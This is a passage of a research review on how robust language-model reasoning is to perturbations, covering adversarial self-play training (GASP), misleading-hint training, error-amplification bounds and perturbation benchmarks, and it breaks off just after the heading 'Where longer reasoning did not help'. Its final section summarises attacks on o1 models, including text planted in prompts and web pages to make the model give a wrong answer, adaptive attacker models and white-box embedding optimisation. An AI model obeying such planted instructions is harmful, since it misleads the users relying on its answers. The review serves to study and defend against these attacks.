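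Recovery can take a lot of extra text. A wrong step made QwQ-32B's solutions 16% longer, and a Wikipedia paragraph made them 167% longer. The Wikipedia paragraph made the smallest model's solutions more than seven times as long.

The models often recovered by expressing doubt, for example by writing "Wait" and going back over the problem. About 15% of sentences in their unaltered reasoning expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after most of the changes. But paraphrasing removed most of the doubtful phrases, and the models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in fewer than 8% of sentences. Their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, although the paraphrased reasoning was still correct.

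The two studies may disagree about small models because they tested different skills. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had small chat models finish a solution somebody else had started, while von Recum and colleagues had models continue their own long chains of thought. Training for reasoning may explain part of the difference. Neither study searched for the changes that would mislead a particular model most, so an attacker who searched for them could succeed more often.

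### GASP: learning to repair a solution

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, trained models to recover from corrupted reasoning. In their method, GASP, a single model both corrupts solutions and repairs them, with different prompts for the two roles. Training works like this:

1. The algorithm picks a maths problem that the original model solved in four attempts out of four, and has the current model write a correct solution.
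2. It keeps the first 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the solution.
3. The corrupting role rewrites roughly the next tenth so that at least one mathematical statement is false but the style stays the same.
4. The solving role sees the problem, the part that was kept and the false passage, and finishes the solution. It scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise.
5. The corrupting role scores 1 if the solving role fails and 0 if it succeeds.
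6. The model also sees the true and false passages side by side and writes a short repair, usually one to four sentences. Training makes this repair more likely when the model sees only the false passage.

The two roles take turns, with five weight updates each. Because the model could already solve these problems, a wrong answer probably comes from the false passage and not from the difficulty of the problem. The solving role's prompt says nothing about errors, so the model can't rely on a warning. The solving role maximises

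J = J_recovery + λ × log p(repair | problem, kept part, false passage)

Bullwinkel and colleagues used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. J_recovery is the usual GRPO objective, with the score from step 4 as the reward. The weight λ starts at 0.07 for three of the models and at 0.04 for the largest, and falls to zero by the end of training.

### Why recovery is rarely rewarded at first

Suppose a baker sells 12 loaves at 3 euros each and 5 rolls at 2 euros each, and we want his total revenue. A correct solution calculates 12 × 3 = 36 and 5 × 2 = 10, and answers 46. The corrupting role changes 36 to 38. A model continuing from there would naturally add 10 and answer 48, which scores 0.

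Li and colleagues ran GRPO with groups of 64 attempts at the same problem. If the model notices the error once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group includes at least one correct answer is

1 − 0.999^64 ≈ 6%

In the other 94% of groups, every attempt scores 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Doubling the group to 128 attempts would double the computation but raise the chance that a group contains a success to only 12%.

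Training a model to imitate repairs such as "Wait, 12 × 3 is 36, not 38" makes it succeed more often. If this raises the recovery rate to 5%, about 96% of groups of 64 attempts will include at least one correct answer, and training can then continue using the reward alone. Several successes are also more informative than one, because a single successful attempt may contain much that had nothing to do with its success.

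Li and colleagues' results complicate this explanation. Before training, their models already recovered in 12% to 15% of cases in the main test. If the rate were 12% on every training problem, nearly every group of 64 would include a success. Either recovery was much rarer on many of the training problems, which were harder than the test problems, or the repairs also help for some other reason.

A small maze experiment suggests another reason. Li and colleagues trained a program to reach a goal from one starting point, then moved it to a misleading corridor. When rewarded only for reaching the goal, the program wandered for a long time and partly lost its ability to follow the original route. When it also imitated its own successful returns to that route, it learned faster and kept the old skill.

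The model could also imitate repairs written by a stronger model. Li and colleagues argue that its own repairs work better, using this approximation for the improvement from one update:

gain ≈ η × ω × p × Q × (length of the gradient of log p)²

Here η is the step size, ω is the weight given to the repair, p is the probability that the model would write the repair after the false passage, and Q is the probability of a correct answer after the repair. All else equal, a repair that is ten times as likely brings ten times the gain. The model did assign higher probability to its own repairs than to GPT-5's.

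However, the paper warns that imitating unlikely text can produce bursts of large gradients, which would partly offset the lower probability. The formula also leaves out interactions between different pieces of text, which the proof assumes are small.

### GASP's results

In the main test, GPT-5 wrote the false passages for grade-school problems that the model had solved four times out of four. The last two columns of this table show how often the model could correct its own wrong answers when asked to revise them:

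| Model | Recovery before | Recovery after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Own mistakes corrected before | Own mistakes corrected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 95.6% | 58.7% | 70.3% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 98.6% | 67.9% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 98.2% | 77.2% | 82.9% | 2.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 98.7% | 84.9% | 93.7% | 4.2% | 10.7% |

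The models also became much better at finding and explaining the first error in someone else's solution. On grade-school problems that they could solve reliably, their scores rose from 12–18% to 87–95%. Without that restriction, the gains were smaller, and the smallest model's score rose from 4.5% to 43.7%.

Training on corrupted reasoning also helped with perturbed problem statements, which were not in the training data. On a complete set of grade-school problems with altered wording, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score rose from 33.3% to 64.8% and Qwen3-8B's from 53.6% to 89.8%. These gains are encouraging evidence of robustness to an unfamiliar attack, but not to one that adapts to the trained model.

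Li and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method. This table shows recovery on the full benchmark, including problems that the models don't solve reliably:

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 10.2% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| GASP without repairs | 26.3% | 19.6% | 28.5% | 34.4% |
| GASP without training the corrupting role | 30.8% | 23.1% | 33.2% | 40.2% |
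| GASP with GPT-5's repairs | 35.5% | 26.5% | 38.5% | 46.4% |
| GASP with GPT-5 as the corrupting role | 74.2% | 75.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Complete GASP | 78.5% | 79.7% | 81.2% | 85.7% |

Leaving out the repairs lowered scores by 51 to 60 points, and using GPT-5's repairs lowered them by nearly as much. Training also worked badly when the corrupting role never improved. But using GPT-5 as the corrupting role lowered scores by only 3 to 5 points, although it did not learn from the solving role's failures. The quality of the false passages may therefore matter more than whether the two roles develop together. GPT-5 also wrote the test passages, which should have given the models trained against it an advantage.

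After GASP, both 1.5-billion-parameter models were more accurate when given a corrupted solution (recovery) than when given only the problem (clean accuracy). R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached 78.5% recovery and 70.3% clean accuracy. This can happen because most corrupted solutions begin with a correct part, which can make the rest of the problem easier. A high recovery rate therefore partly reflects help from that correct part.

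The low recovery rates before training are harder to explain. Von Recum and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered 65.3% of the time, while Li and colleagues found 12.4%. For two different models with 8 billion parameters, they found 94.0% and 14.7% respectively. Some of von Recum and colleagues' changes were harmless, and most affected only one step, while Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to rewrite about a tenth of the solution. Li and colleagues also limited solutions to 1,024 tokens during training. If they used the same limit in the tests, it would have penalised models that need a lot of text to recover. I suspect that reasoning models are less fragile than GASP's starting figures suggest, in which case GASP's benefit is also smaller than reported.

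### Seirênes: misleading hints

Seirênes, the method of Zhang and colleagues, leaves the chain of thought alone and adds a misleading hint to the problem. One model again plays both roles. For each problem it makes eight attempts without a hint, writes two misleading hints, and makes eight attempts with each of them. It trains on all three kinds of text, so it also keeps practising on clean problems. The reward for a hint is

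success rate without the hint − success rate with the hint

If the model succeeds in seven of eight attempts without the hint and two of eight with it, the reward is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625. If it succeeds only once without the hint and never with it, the reward is 0.125, because it would probably have failed even without the hint. GASP deals with the same difficulty by using only problems the model can already solve.

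The trained model learned to write hints that start with something true and then go wrong. One competition problem asks which numbers keep their value when their digits are read in a different base. The hint suggested that only numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2 do, which sounds plausible but is wrong. Hints from the 4-billion-parameter model also misled much stronger models. Across seven sets of problems, the hints lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.4% to 73.2% and GPT-5.1's from 39.6% to 35.7%.

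Training against the hints improved performance on problems without any. These are average accuracies on seven maths benchmarks, compared with DAPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, on the same training budget:

| Model | Before | DAPO | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

Any training on maths problems is likely to help, so the comparison with DAPO matters most. In that comparison, the hints add about 4 to 6 points, roughly half of the total improvement.

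Hints written before training were less useful because the model soon learned to resist them. Zhang and colleagues counted the training steps in which hints lowered the success rate by more than 5 points. With a fixed set of hints from Gemini 3 Flash, the share of such steps fell from 3.9% in the first half of training to 1.0% in the second. With Seirênes, it rose from 18.4% to 20.4%. This needn't conflict with GPT-5's good results in GASP, because GPT-5 could write new false passages there for the model's latest solutions.

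AdvChain resembles GASP more than Seirênes because it corrupts the reasoning rather than the problem. According to Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, AdvChain makes models more robust by fine-tuning them on corrupted chains of thought, and Zhu and colleagues proposed it after finding that early errors can grow through later steps.

Seirênes also helped with some distractions that were not in its training. The loss from distracting text fell from 9.4% to 4.9% on the general-knowledge test and from 19.0% to 16.2% on the science test. The loss from irrelevant sentences in grade-school maths stayed at about 3%.

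### Better reasoning or a habit of checking?

A model that recovers from planted errors may have become better at reasoning, or it may have learned to recheck whatever it has just read. GASP could easily teach rechecking, because in every solution that the solving role trained on, a false passage came immediately before the point where it took over. The corrupting role was also instructed to change existing numbers where it could, so redoing the last few lines of arithmetic would often be enough to correct the error.

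The results on the models' own mistakes support the same conclusion. After GASP, the models recovered from 96–99% of planted errors but corrected only 6–11% of their own wrong answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the planted errors were in problems that the models could solve, while their own mistakes were often in problems that they couldn't. But users will mostly encounter the models' own mistakes. Accuracy on clean problems was also higher after GASP, which is evidence of a wider benefit, although Li and colleagues did not compare GASP with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning on clean problems.

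Von Recum and colleagues tested whether prompting doubt helps by adding "Wait" after each change in the logic problems. When the change was the start of an unrelated solution, 10% of the way through, adding "Wait" raised recovery by 20.5 points. When the change was a wrong step, it raised recovery by less than 1 point, wherever the step came. Prompting doubt seems to help a model that has lost track of the question, but does little to help it find a specific error.

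MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark by Huang and colleagues, makes simple and hard edits to competition problems. Simple edits leave the original solution method usable, while hard edits make it invalid even though the problem looks much the same. For the baker's 12 loaves, a simple edit would change the price from 3 euros to 4. A hard edit would make each loaf 10 cents cheaper than the one before. The total would then be 29.40 euros, so a model that multiplies 12 by 3 would be wrong despite correct arithmetic. Unlike perturbations in the usual sense, these edits can change the correct answer.

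Zhang and colleagues tested their trained Qwen3-4B model on MATH-Perturb, along with three models trained on helpful hints or corrections:

| Training | Simple edits | Hard edits |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 93.9% | 73.9% |
| Scaf-GRPO (helpful hints) | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| InT (corrections of reasoning errors) | 94.8% | 76.1% |
| SAGE (helpful hints) | 95.7% | 76.3% |
| Seirênes (misleading hints) | 97.4% | 79.1% |

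Seirênes gained 5.2 points on the hard edits, which checking arithmetic alone could hardly achieve. I take this as modest evidence of better reasoning. But Seirênes removed only 20% of the errors on hard edits, compared with 57% on simple ones, so the model still often fails when a familiar method stops working. The test also leaves out DAPO, which improved the same model's average on ordinary benchmarks by 4.3 points without any misleading hints, so ordinary training would probably have produced some of the gain on hard edits too.

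Li and colleagues did not test GASP on MATH-Perturb. Comparing GASP with ordinary reinforcement learning on that benchmark, using the same budget for both, would help to separate better reasoning from a habit of checking. It would also help to give the trained models error-free partial solutions and count how often they "correct" steps that were right.

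## Does the complexity of reasoning steps matter more than the number of perturbations seen?

The evidence does not show whether the complexity of reasoning steps matters more than the number of perturbations, because most researchers have varied only one of the two. Those who varied the reasoning steps mostly trained on clean solutions. Their results suggest that the number of steps matters less than how strongly each step depends on the ones before it.

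### What "complexity" and "number" can mean

A solution can be complex because it has many steps, because each step is hard, or because later steps rely on earlier ones. To add up a baker's income from loaves and rolls, a model does two multiplications and an addition. The multiplications are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the other. Calculating three years of compound interest also takes three steps, but each step after the first uses the previous result, so a mistake in the first year carries through to the end. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers in one go is a single step, but it is harder than any of the steps above.

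The number of perturbations may mean how many perturbed examples are in the training data, how many kinds of attack they include, or how many changes are made to one test problem. More perturbed examples of the same kind soon stop helping image classifiers much, as the plateau in the attacked share shows, but new kinds of attack can still help a lot. The number of changes to a test problem measures the strength of the attack, since the model has not seen those changes in training.

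### The error amplification factor

A model fine-tuned on worked solutions learns to predict each step from correct earlier steps. In use, it has to build on its own steps, including any mistakes. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026, not the team behind GASP) derives an upper limit on how much this raises the loss at the final step.

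They start with the sensitivity J(i→t), the most that the output of step t can move, per unit, when the output of step i moves slightly. An error at step i can reach step t directly or by way of the steps in between. Multiplying the sensitivities along each route and adding up the routes gives the total effect, ρ:

ρ(i→t) = J(i→t) + sum over steps k between i and t of [ J(k→t) × ρ(i→k) ]

The error amplification factor is the sum of ρ(i→T) over all the steps before the final step, T. The bound on the extra loss is

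extra loss ≤ C₁ × Σ ρ(t→T) × ε_t + ½ × C₁ × C₂ × Σ ρ(t→T) × (r₁ + … + r_{t−1})²

Here ε_t is the largest error the model makes at step t when the earlier steps are correct, and r_t is the largest error when it builds on its own steps. C₁ bounds how fast the loss changes with the model's output. C₂ bounds how fast the sensitivities change, and the term containing it accounts for errors too large for a linear approximation.

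Suppose each step depends only on the one before it and multiplies any error it inherits by the same factor, called its sensitivity. Over ten steps, a sensitivity of 1.2 multiplies an error by 1.2^10, or about 6.2, while a sensitivity of 0.8 shrinks it to 0.8^10, or about 0.11, of its original size. The model can also make a new error at every step. If it adds an error of 0.01 at each of ten steps, and these errors pass through between one and ten later steps, the total at the end is about 0.31 for a sensitivity of 1.2 and 0.036 for 0.8. As the chain gets longer, the first total grows without limit and the second stays below 0.04.

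The result changes if every step depends directly on all the earlier ones. Suppose each dependence has a sensitivity of 0.2. The number of routes from an early error to the final step doubles with each extra step, and after ten steps the error is 0.2 × 1.2^9, or about 1.03, times its original size. If each step used only the previous result, the same sensitivity would reduce the error to about a ten-millionth of its original size. Two solutions with the same number of steps and equally weak links can therefore differ enormously in how much an early error affects the final step.

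A smaller error can still make the answer wrong, as when GPT-4o-mini halved 54 buttons instead of 56 and the error shrank from 2 to 1. Li and colleagues measure errors as distances between embeddings, so a low factor does not guarantee a correct answer.

### How loose the bound is

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models to carry out Bellman-Ford, an algorithm for finding shortest paths, on networks of ten points. They then compared the extra loss with the bound:

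| Model | Extra loss, 2 steps | Extra loss, 5 steps | Bound, 5 steps | Bound divided by extra loss, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.08 | 0.83 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Llama-1B | 0.05 | 1.84 | 4.3 million | 2.3 million |
| Gemma-2B | 0.09 | 2.11 | 320,000 | 150,000 |

For Qwen-1.5B, the bound was 6 to 9 times the extra loss at every length. A bound of 4.3 million is too loose to be informative when the loss is about 2. Most of the difference between the two models' bounds comes from C₂, which was about 6 for Qwen-1.5B and above 3,000 for Llama-1B. Even these values are not strict limits, because the researchers estimated the largest sensitivities from the examples in their dataset, and an unusual input could exceed them.

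The published extra losses grow more slowly than exponentially, although the paper describes the bound as growing exponentially and the extra loss as following it closely. An exponential curve rises by the same ratio at each step, but Qwen-1.5B's extra loss roughly tripled from two steps to three, then rose by factors of 1.9 and 1.8. The ratios also fell for the other two models. With four lengths per model, the data show little more than that errors accumulate faster than in proportion to length.

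The bound may still be useful for comparing ways of training the same model. On Llama-1B and Gemma-2B, it ranked three training methods in the same order as the measured loss did.

### Steps, examples and algorithms

Li and colleagues also trained models on a random selection of the steps in each solution, using Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths, and Prim's, which finds the lowest-weight network connecting every point. Dropping steps made the amplification factor 92 and 181 times smaller, respectively, and the models did better than those trained on full solutions. Part of that reduction is automatic, because the factor is a sum over steps and a shorter solution has fewer of them.

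Cutting steps reduces one kind of complexity but increases another, because each remaining step covers more of the computation and the model makes larger errors in it. The best balance depends on the task. In the final experiments, the researchers kept 10% or 20% of the steps for five graph algorithms but all of the steps for two tasks that involve keeping track of symbols. Writing out every step was not reliably better than writing none. It raised accuracy from 53.3% to 73.1% on Dijkstra's algorithm but lowered it from 71.4% to 54.6% on depth-first search, which explores a network one branch at a time.

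Another way to reduce the factor is to round the model's weights to a few possible values during training. On Prim's algorithm, the coarsest rounding cut the factor from 69.8 to 11.9 and raised accuracy from 62.3% to 66.3%. On Bellman-Ford, the coarsest rounding again gave the lowest factor but also the lowest accuracy, 69.6% compared with 75.3% without rounding, because the errors at individual steps grew by more than half. Milder rounding hardly changed the factor but raised accuracy to 80.3%. The factor is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless the errors it multiplies are also known. It is also a poor guide across tasks. Without rounding, the Bellman-Ford model had two and a half times the factor of the Prim model but was 13 points more accurate.

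In a further test, the researchers varied the number of training examples (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000) and the algorithm. They added random noise to the trained weights and measured how much the loss rose. More examples made the models more stable on every task, though the paper does not report by how much. For pairs of algorithms that solve the same problem, it reports ratios of the Hessian trace, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move. The trace was less than half as large for Dijkstra's algorithm as for Bellman-Ford, and 15 times smaller for Kruskal's algorithm than for Prim's.

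A fifteenfold difference suggests that the procedure matters a great deal. We can't compare its effect with that of more examples without figures for both, and noise in the weights is different from an attack on the input. Still, a developer who can choose which procedure a model learns may gain more from choosing one that tolerates errors than from collecting more solutions.

In the same test, models needed fewer training examples when the solutions contained more intermediate steps. This seems to conflict with the benefit of dropping steps. The two results could both be true if detailed solutions are easier to learn from when data is scarce, and shorter ones accumulate fewer errors once the model has learned the task.

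### A bound on altered questions

Instead of mistakes in the steps, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, studied changes to the question. They treat reasoning as a repeated update, in which the model's internal state after each step depends on its previous state and on the question. A change in the previous state affects the new state by at most γ (gamma) times its size, and a change in the question by at most C times its size. If someone changes the question by an amount δ, the change in the state after K steps is at most

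( A × γ^K + C / (1 − γ) × (1 − γ^K) ) × δ

where A is the largest change after the first step, relative to δ. They assume that γ is below 1. As K grows, γ^K vanishes and the bound approaches C × δ / (1 − γ), which is not zero. From this they conclude that more steps dampen a perturbation but can never remove it.

The dampening does not follow from the formula. The bound falls with more steps only if A is larger than C / (1 − γ). But in the paper's set-up, reasoning starts from the same blank state for every question, so any difference after one step can come only from the question, and A cannot be larger than C. A is therefore smaller than C / (1 − γ) whenever γ is between 0 and 1, and the bound rises with more steps. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, the bound rises from 1.5 at one step to 1.97 at five, and levels off at 2.

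The formula shows that the effect stays bounded however long the reasoning runs, provided that γ is below 1. It doesn't prove that some effect always remains, because it gives only an upper limit and the true effect could be well below it.

The experiments are better evidence for dampening. Wang and colleagues gave four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters the same maths, science and general-knowledge questions with differently worded prompts, and measured how much the answers varied. They also told the models to reason in a set number of steps, from 1 to 16, and counted the steps afterwards because the models did not always use the number requested. Answers varied less as the number of steps rose, until the improvement levelled off.

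These perturbations came from programs that search for better prompts, so nobody chose them to mislead a model. The measure is also based on agreement between answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer to every prompt gets a perfect score. Differences between the four models may also explain some of the trend, because the published curves combine their results. On competition maths, Qwen3-8B, which writes long chains of thought, had about a fifth as much variation as the older Llama2-7b, but it also answered 77.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.2% for Llama2-7b.

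### How errors can both grow and fade

The two bounds use almost the same arithmetic, though they appear to contradict each other. In both, the disturbance after a step is a multiple of the disturbance before it, plus a new term. That term is the model's latest mistake in Li and colleagues' bound. In Wang and colleagues' bound, it is the altered question, which the model consults again at every step. Disturbances grow if the multiple is above 1 and settle down if it is below 1. Wang and colleagues assume it is below 1, while Li and colleagues measure it instead.

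Li and colleagues also prove that it can be below 1. They analyse a very small transformer that learns gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate by repeatedly moving it towards the answer. If each step removes 40% of the remaining distance, it also removes 40% of any earlier mistake, so ten steps leave only 0.6% of that mistake. In their experiments with this kind of task, longer reasoning gave lower losses.

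Extra steps therefore help when they return to the question and move the result closer to the right answer, but a step that relies on the previous result without checking it passes on any error and may enlarge it. A model that detects a false step and redoes it, as GASP trains models to do, almost eliminates the effect of that error.

This may explain why the measurements differ. Li and colleagues trained small models to reproduce the steps of an algorithm, where each step relies on the one before. Wang and colleagues used general-purpose models, some of which often reconsider their work. Neither study deliberately attacked its models, so an adversary might find inputs for which the multiple is well above 1 even in a model that is usually stable.

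### Do longer problems suffer more from perturbations?

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) found in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* that perturbations did not do steadily more damage to problems with longer solutions. They tested 13 models on grade-school maths problems and counted a problem's steps as the number of sentences in its standard solution. The damage varied by only about five to ten percentage points across solution lengths. They had expected it to rise with length, as it should if errors usually grew from step to step.

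The most harmful perturbation in the study filled up to 90% of the text a model can take in with irrelevant documents, such as encyclopedia pages and financial statements. It lowered the ten models' scores by an average of 56 percentage points. But in about 30% of these cases the model gave no answer, and often repeated itself until it ran out of space. A model that never starts on a problem fails regardless of how many steps the problem has, so this result provides little evidence about how errors spread through reasoning.

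The two milder perturbations, misleading instructions and unneeded background details, lowered scores by an average of 8.5 and 7 points respectively. Each experiment used only 56 problems, mostly with one attempt each, and very few of the problems had the longest solutions. Pooling the models helps, but a moderate effect of length could easily have gone unnoticed.

*RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence that length is not the main difficulty. Their program turns a maths problem into computer code, alters the code, runs it to get the new answer, and has a language model describe the alteration in words. They count steps as operations in the code. Some alterations only replace the numbers or add useless information. Others revise something the problem has already stated. For example, after the problem says that the baker sells 12 loaves, a revision might add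 "now assume that he sells 20", or set his income from rolls to zero if he sells more than ten loaves.

Averaged over all models, accuracy was clearly lower on three-step problems with a revision than on original seven-step problems. Problems with a revision were also harder than originals with the same number of steps. Replacing a fact and following the consequences through the solution was evidently harder for the models than doing four more operations in a familiar order.

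Revisions like these change the correct answer, so they are not perturbations in the usual sense. A model that fails on them has not necessarily been misled by irrelevant text. Adding useless information, which is a perturbation, did little harm to the larger models. Nearly all the models lost about 10% of their accuracy when the numbers were changed, even though the solution method stayed the same, which suggests that they partly remembered the published problems. A manual check found that up to 7% of the altered problems were faulty, too few to explain the larger drops. The models in the main comparison, such as GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle revisions much better.

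Another of the paper's experiments varied the eight worked problems that each model saw before the test question. When these included both original problems and altered versions of them, most models did much better on altered test problems than when they saw only originals, and better than when they saw only altered ones. Part of the difficulty was therefore unfamiliarity, which a few well-chosen examples reduced. Because the examples were in the prompt and did not change the weights, the result does not show how many a model would need in training.

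### Several changes to the same problem

An attacker can also add more distractions to one problem. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, put one, two or four irrelevant sentences in front of logic questions. The sentences were encyclopedia facts, obvious truths such as "True is not false", or statements that looked like premises, such as "All dresses are clothes". Models that reasoned in ordinary language lost almost no accuracy, averaging 73% to 74%. They had some help from the prompt, which warned them about irrelevant details and included some in two of its three worked examples.

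Distractions did more harm when the model had to translate the question into formal logic for a separate program to solve. For the two models that did best at this, the number of sentences mattered only for some kinds:

- Encyclopedia facts had a negligible effect, however many there were.
- One obvious truth lowered accuracy, but more of them did not lower it further.
- Each additional statement that looked like a premise lowered accuracy again.

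Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the obvious truths all use the same unfamiliar construction, which the model either handles or doesn't, while each new premise can require a new construction. On this explanation, the effect depends on how many different difficulties the sentences introduce, and repeating one adds little. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found that the choice of attack prompts in training mattered more than their number.

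Negating a single premise, usually with one "not", lowered average accuracy by 12 to 13 points, more than adding any number of irrelevant sentences did. Accuracy also fell for models that reasoned in ordinary language. The negation reverses the correct answer, as the revisions in *RE-IMAGINE* often do, and contradicts common knowledge.

Combining different kinds of change usually lowers accuracy further. Xu and colleagues found that several alterations together did more damage than one. When Chatziveroglou and colleagues combined misleading instructions with unneeded details, models lost 12.9 points on average. That is more than the loss from either change alone, but less than the two losses' sum of 15.5 points. One model, Command R+, strongly affects this average, because it lost 41 points with the combination and about 11 with each part. Without it, the average loss from the combination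 was 10.6 points.

### More training examples or longer training chains?

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, varied both the length of the reasoning and the amount of training data, though all the data in their main experiments were clean. They ask how well a model that has learned individual steps can combine them into longer solutions that it has never seen. Part of the error comes from having limited data, and their bound on that part grows in proportion to

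√(T / n)

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of training examples for each step. The total number of training steps, N, is n × T, so the same expression can be written as T / √N. Keeping it constant while doubling the length of the solution takes four times as many training steps.

This bound treats any wrong step as a failure of the whole solution, so it ignores how far an error grows afterwards. The amplification factor can be added with a simple model. Suppose that each step depends only on the last, and that the error at a single step shrinks in proportion to 1 / √N. The table shows how much more training data it would take to go from ten steps to twenty with the same final error:

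| Sensitivity of each step to the last | Amplification factor, 10 steps | Amplification factor, 20 steps | Training steps needed, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.2 times |
| 1.0 | 10 | 20 | 4 times |
| 1.2 | 31 | 224 | 52 times |

If errors shrink from step to step, a little more data makes up for doubling the length of the chain, but if they grow by a fifth at each step, no realistic amount of data would make up for repeated doubling for long. Whether complexity matters more than the number of examples may therefore have no general answer, because it depends on whether the sensitivity is above or below 1, which training could also change. These figures are for clean examples and a very simple chain. Perturbed examples might reduce the sensitivity itself, which would help far more than reducing the error made at each step.

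The experiments of Liang and colleagues show that the arrangement of the data can matter more than its amount. They trained Qwen3-4B to apply operations such as reversing or rotating to a short sequence of symbols. Three of the training sets contained about 5,000 steps each, but divided them into solutions of different lengths. These are the accuracies on new problems:

| Training solutions | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
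|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 with one step | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| About 1,660 with three steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 833 with three steps and 500 with five | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

On nine-step problems, the model trained on the fewest solutions did four times as well as the model trained on the most. If the model in the first row were equally likely to make a mistake at every step, its 91.8% accuracy on three-step problems would mean about 77% on nine-step problems. It got 22.3%, so it must have handled the steps of long solutions worse than those of short ones, probably because it had never seen one step follow another in training. Errors also fell as the researchers increased the training set from a tenth of its full size, particularly on longer problems.

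The content of the steps also mattered. Each step normally repeated the current sequence and listed the remaining operations. Removing this information from the training solutions lowered average accuracy only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems, but from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems. The amplification factor could explain this. If the previous step doesn't record everything needed to continue, the model has to use several earlier steps, so an error in any one step can affect the final answer in more ways.

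Training on these altered solutions, or on the shortened ones of Li and colleagues, is not adversarial training. Nobody searched for the change most likely to make the model fail, and the altered text was the target the model learned to write. In adversarial training, the input is altered and the target stays correct. A model trained on solutions with missing steps learns to skip steps but gets no practice in recovering from a misleading one. Training on solutions with wrong steps would be even further from adversarial training, because the model would learn to write the wrong steps itself. If such a model still reached correct answers, that would show that it tolerates imperfect training data, but not that it resists attacks.

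### An experiment that would separate the two

None of these studies varies both the complexity of the reasoning and the number of perturbations in training. An experiment that did so could use symbol sequences like those of Liang and colleagues, because the operations can be combined freely and a program can check every step. It would vary four things independently:

- the number of steps in a solution, for example 3, 6 or 12
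- whether each step uses only the last result or also earlier ones
- the number of training solutions with a false step inserted, for example 0, 500, 2,000 or 8,000
- the number of kinds of false step, for example one or eight

Using the same operations throughout would keep the difficulty of individual steps roughly constant. Every model would train on the same total number of solutions for the same number of updates, so models given fewer perturbed solutions would get more clean ones. Otherwise, the models that saw more perturbations would also get more practice at the task. As in GASP, the false steps should mislead the current model on problems it can otherwise solve, and the model should learn to finish the solution correctly without learning to write the false step.

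The test should use a new attacker trained against each finished model. It should also include error-free partial solutions and at least one kind of false step that no model saw in training. Measuring the amplification factor before and after training would show whether perturbed examples reduce the spread of errors or only make each step more accurate.

Reasoning steps and perturbed examples come in different units, so their effects are better compared by measuring how many times more perturbed solutions a model must train on to make up for doubling a solution's length. If about four times as many are enough, errors are simply adding up, and more data is a workable remedy. If even sixteen times as many are not enough when steps depend on several earlier results, but a few are enough when each step depends only on the last, the structure of the reasoning matters more. If training on eight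 kinds of false step protects a model much better than training on the same number of examples of one kind, developers should worry less about the number of steps or examples and more about variety.

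## Does longer reasoning before answering make a model robust without adversarial training?

Longer reasoning can make a language model more robust without adversarial training, but mainly when the prompt states a clear rule for the model to apply. It has helped much less against reworded harmful requests and perturbed images.

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two 2024 models that write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning doesn't require developers to guess in advance what attackers will change, and it usually improves ordinary performance too.

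### Where attacks stopped working

In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. Zaremba and colleagues varied how long the model reasoned by requesting different levels of effort, and measured the compute it used.

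One attack filled the prompt with many examples of the wrong behaviour. Another used a language model that revised its attack after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. When the attacker's effort stayed fixed, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases it rose at first, probably because the model needs some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions, such as multiplying the answer by seven. With longer reasoning, attacks that planted instructions in a web page the model had to read also stopped working in most settings.

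In the strongest attack, the attacker had white-box access and directly optimised the embeddings between the markers. More reasoning still helped on nearly all tasks, but an attacker who could add enough unrestricted embeddings almost always succeeded.

These tasks favour the defender because the prompt specifies exactly which text to distrust. They show that reasoning helps a model apply a rule, which is easier than working out what the rule should be.

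### Where longer reasoning did not help

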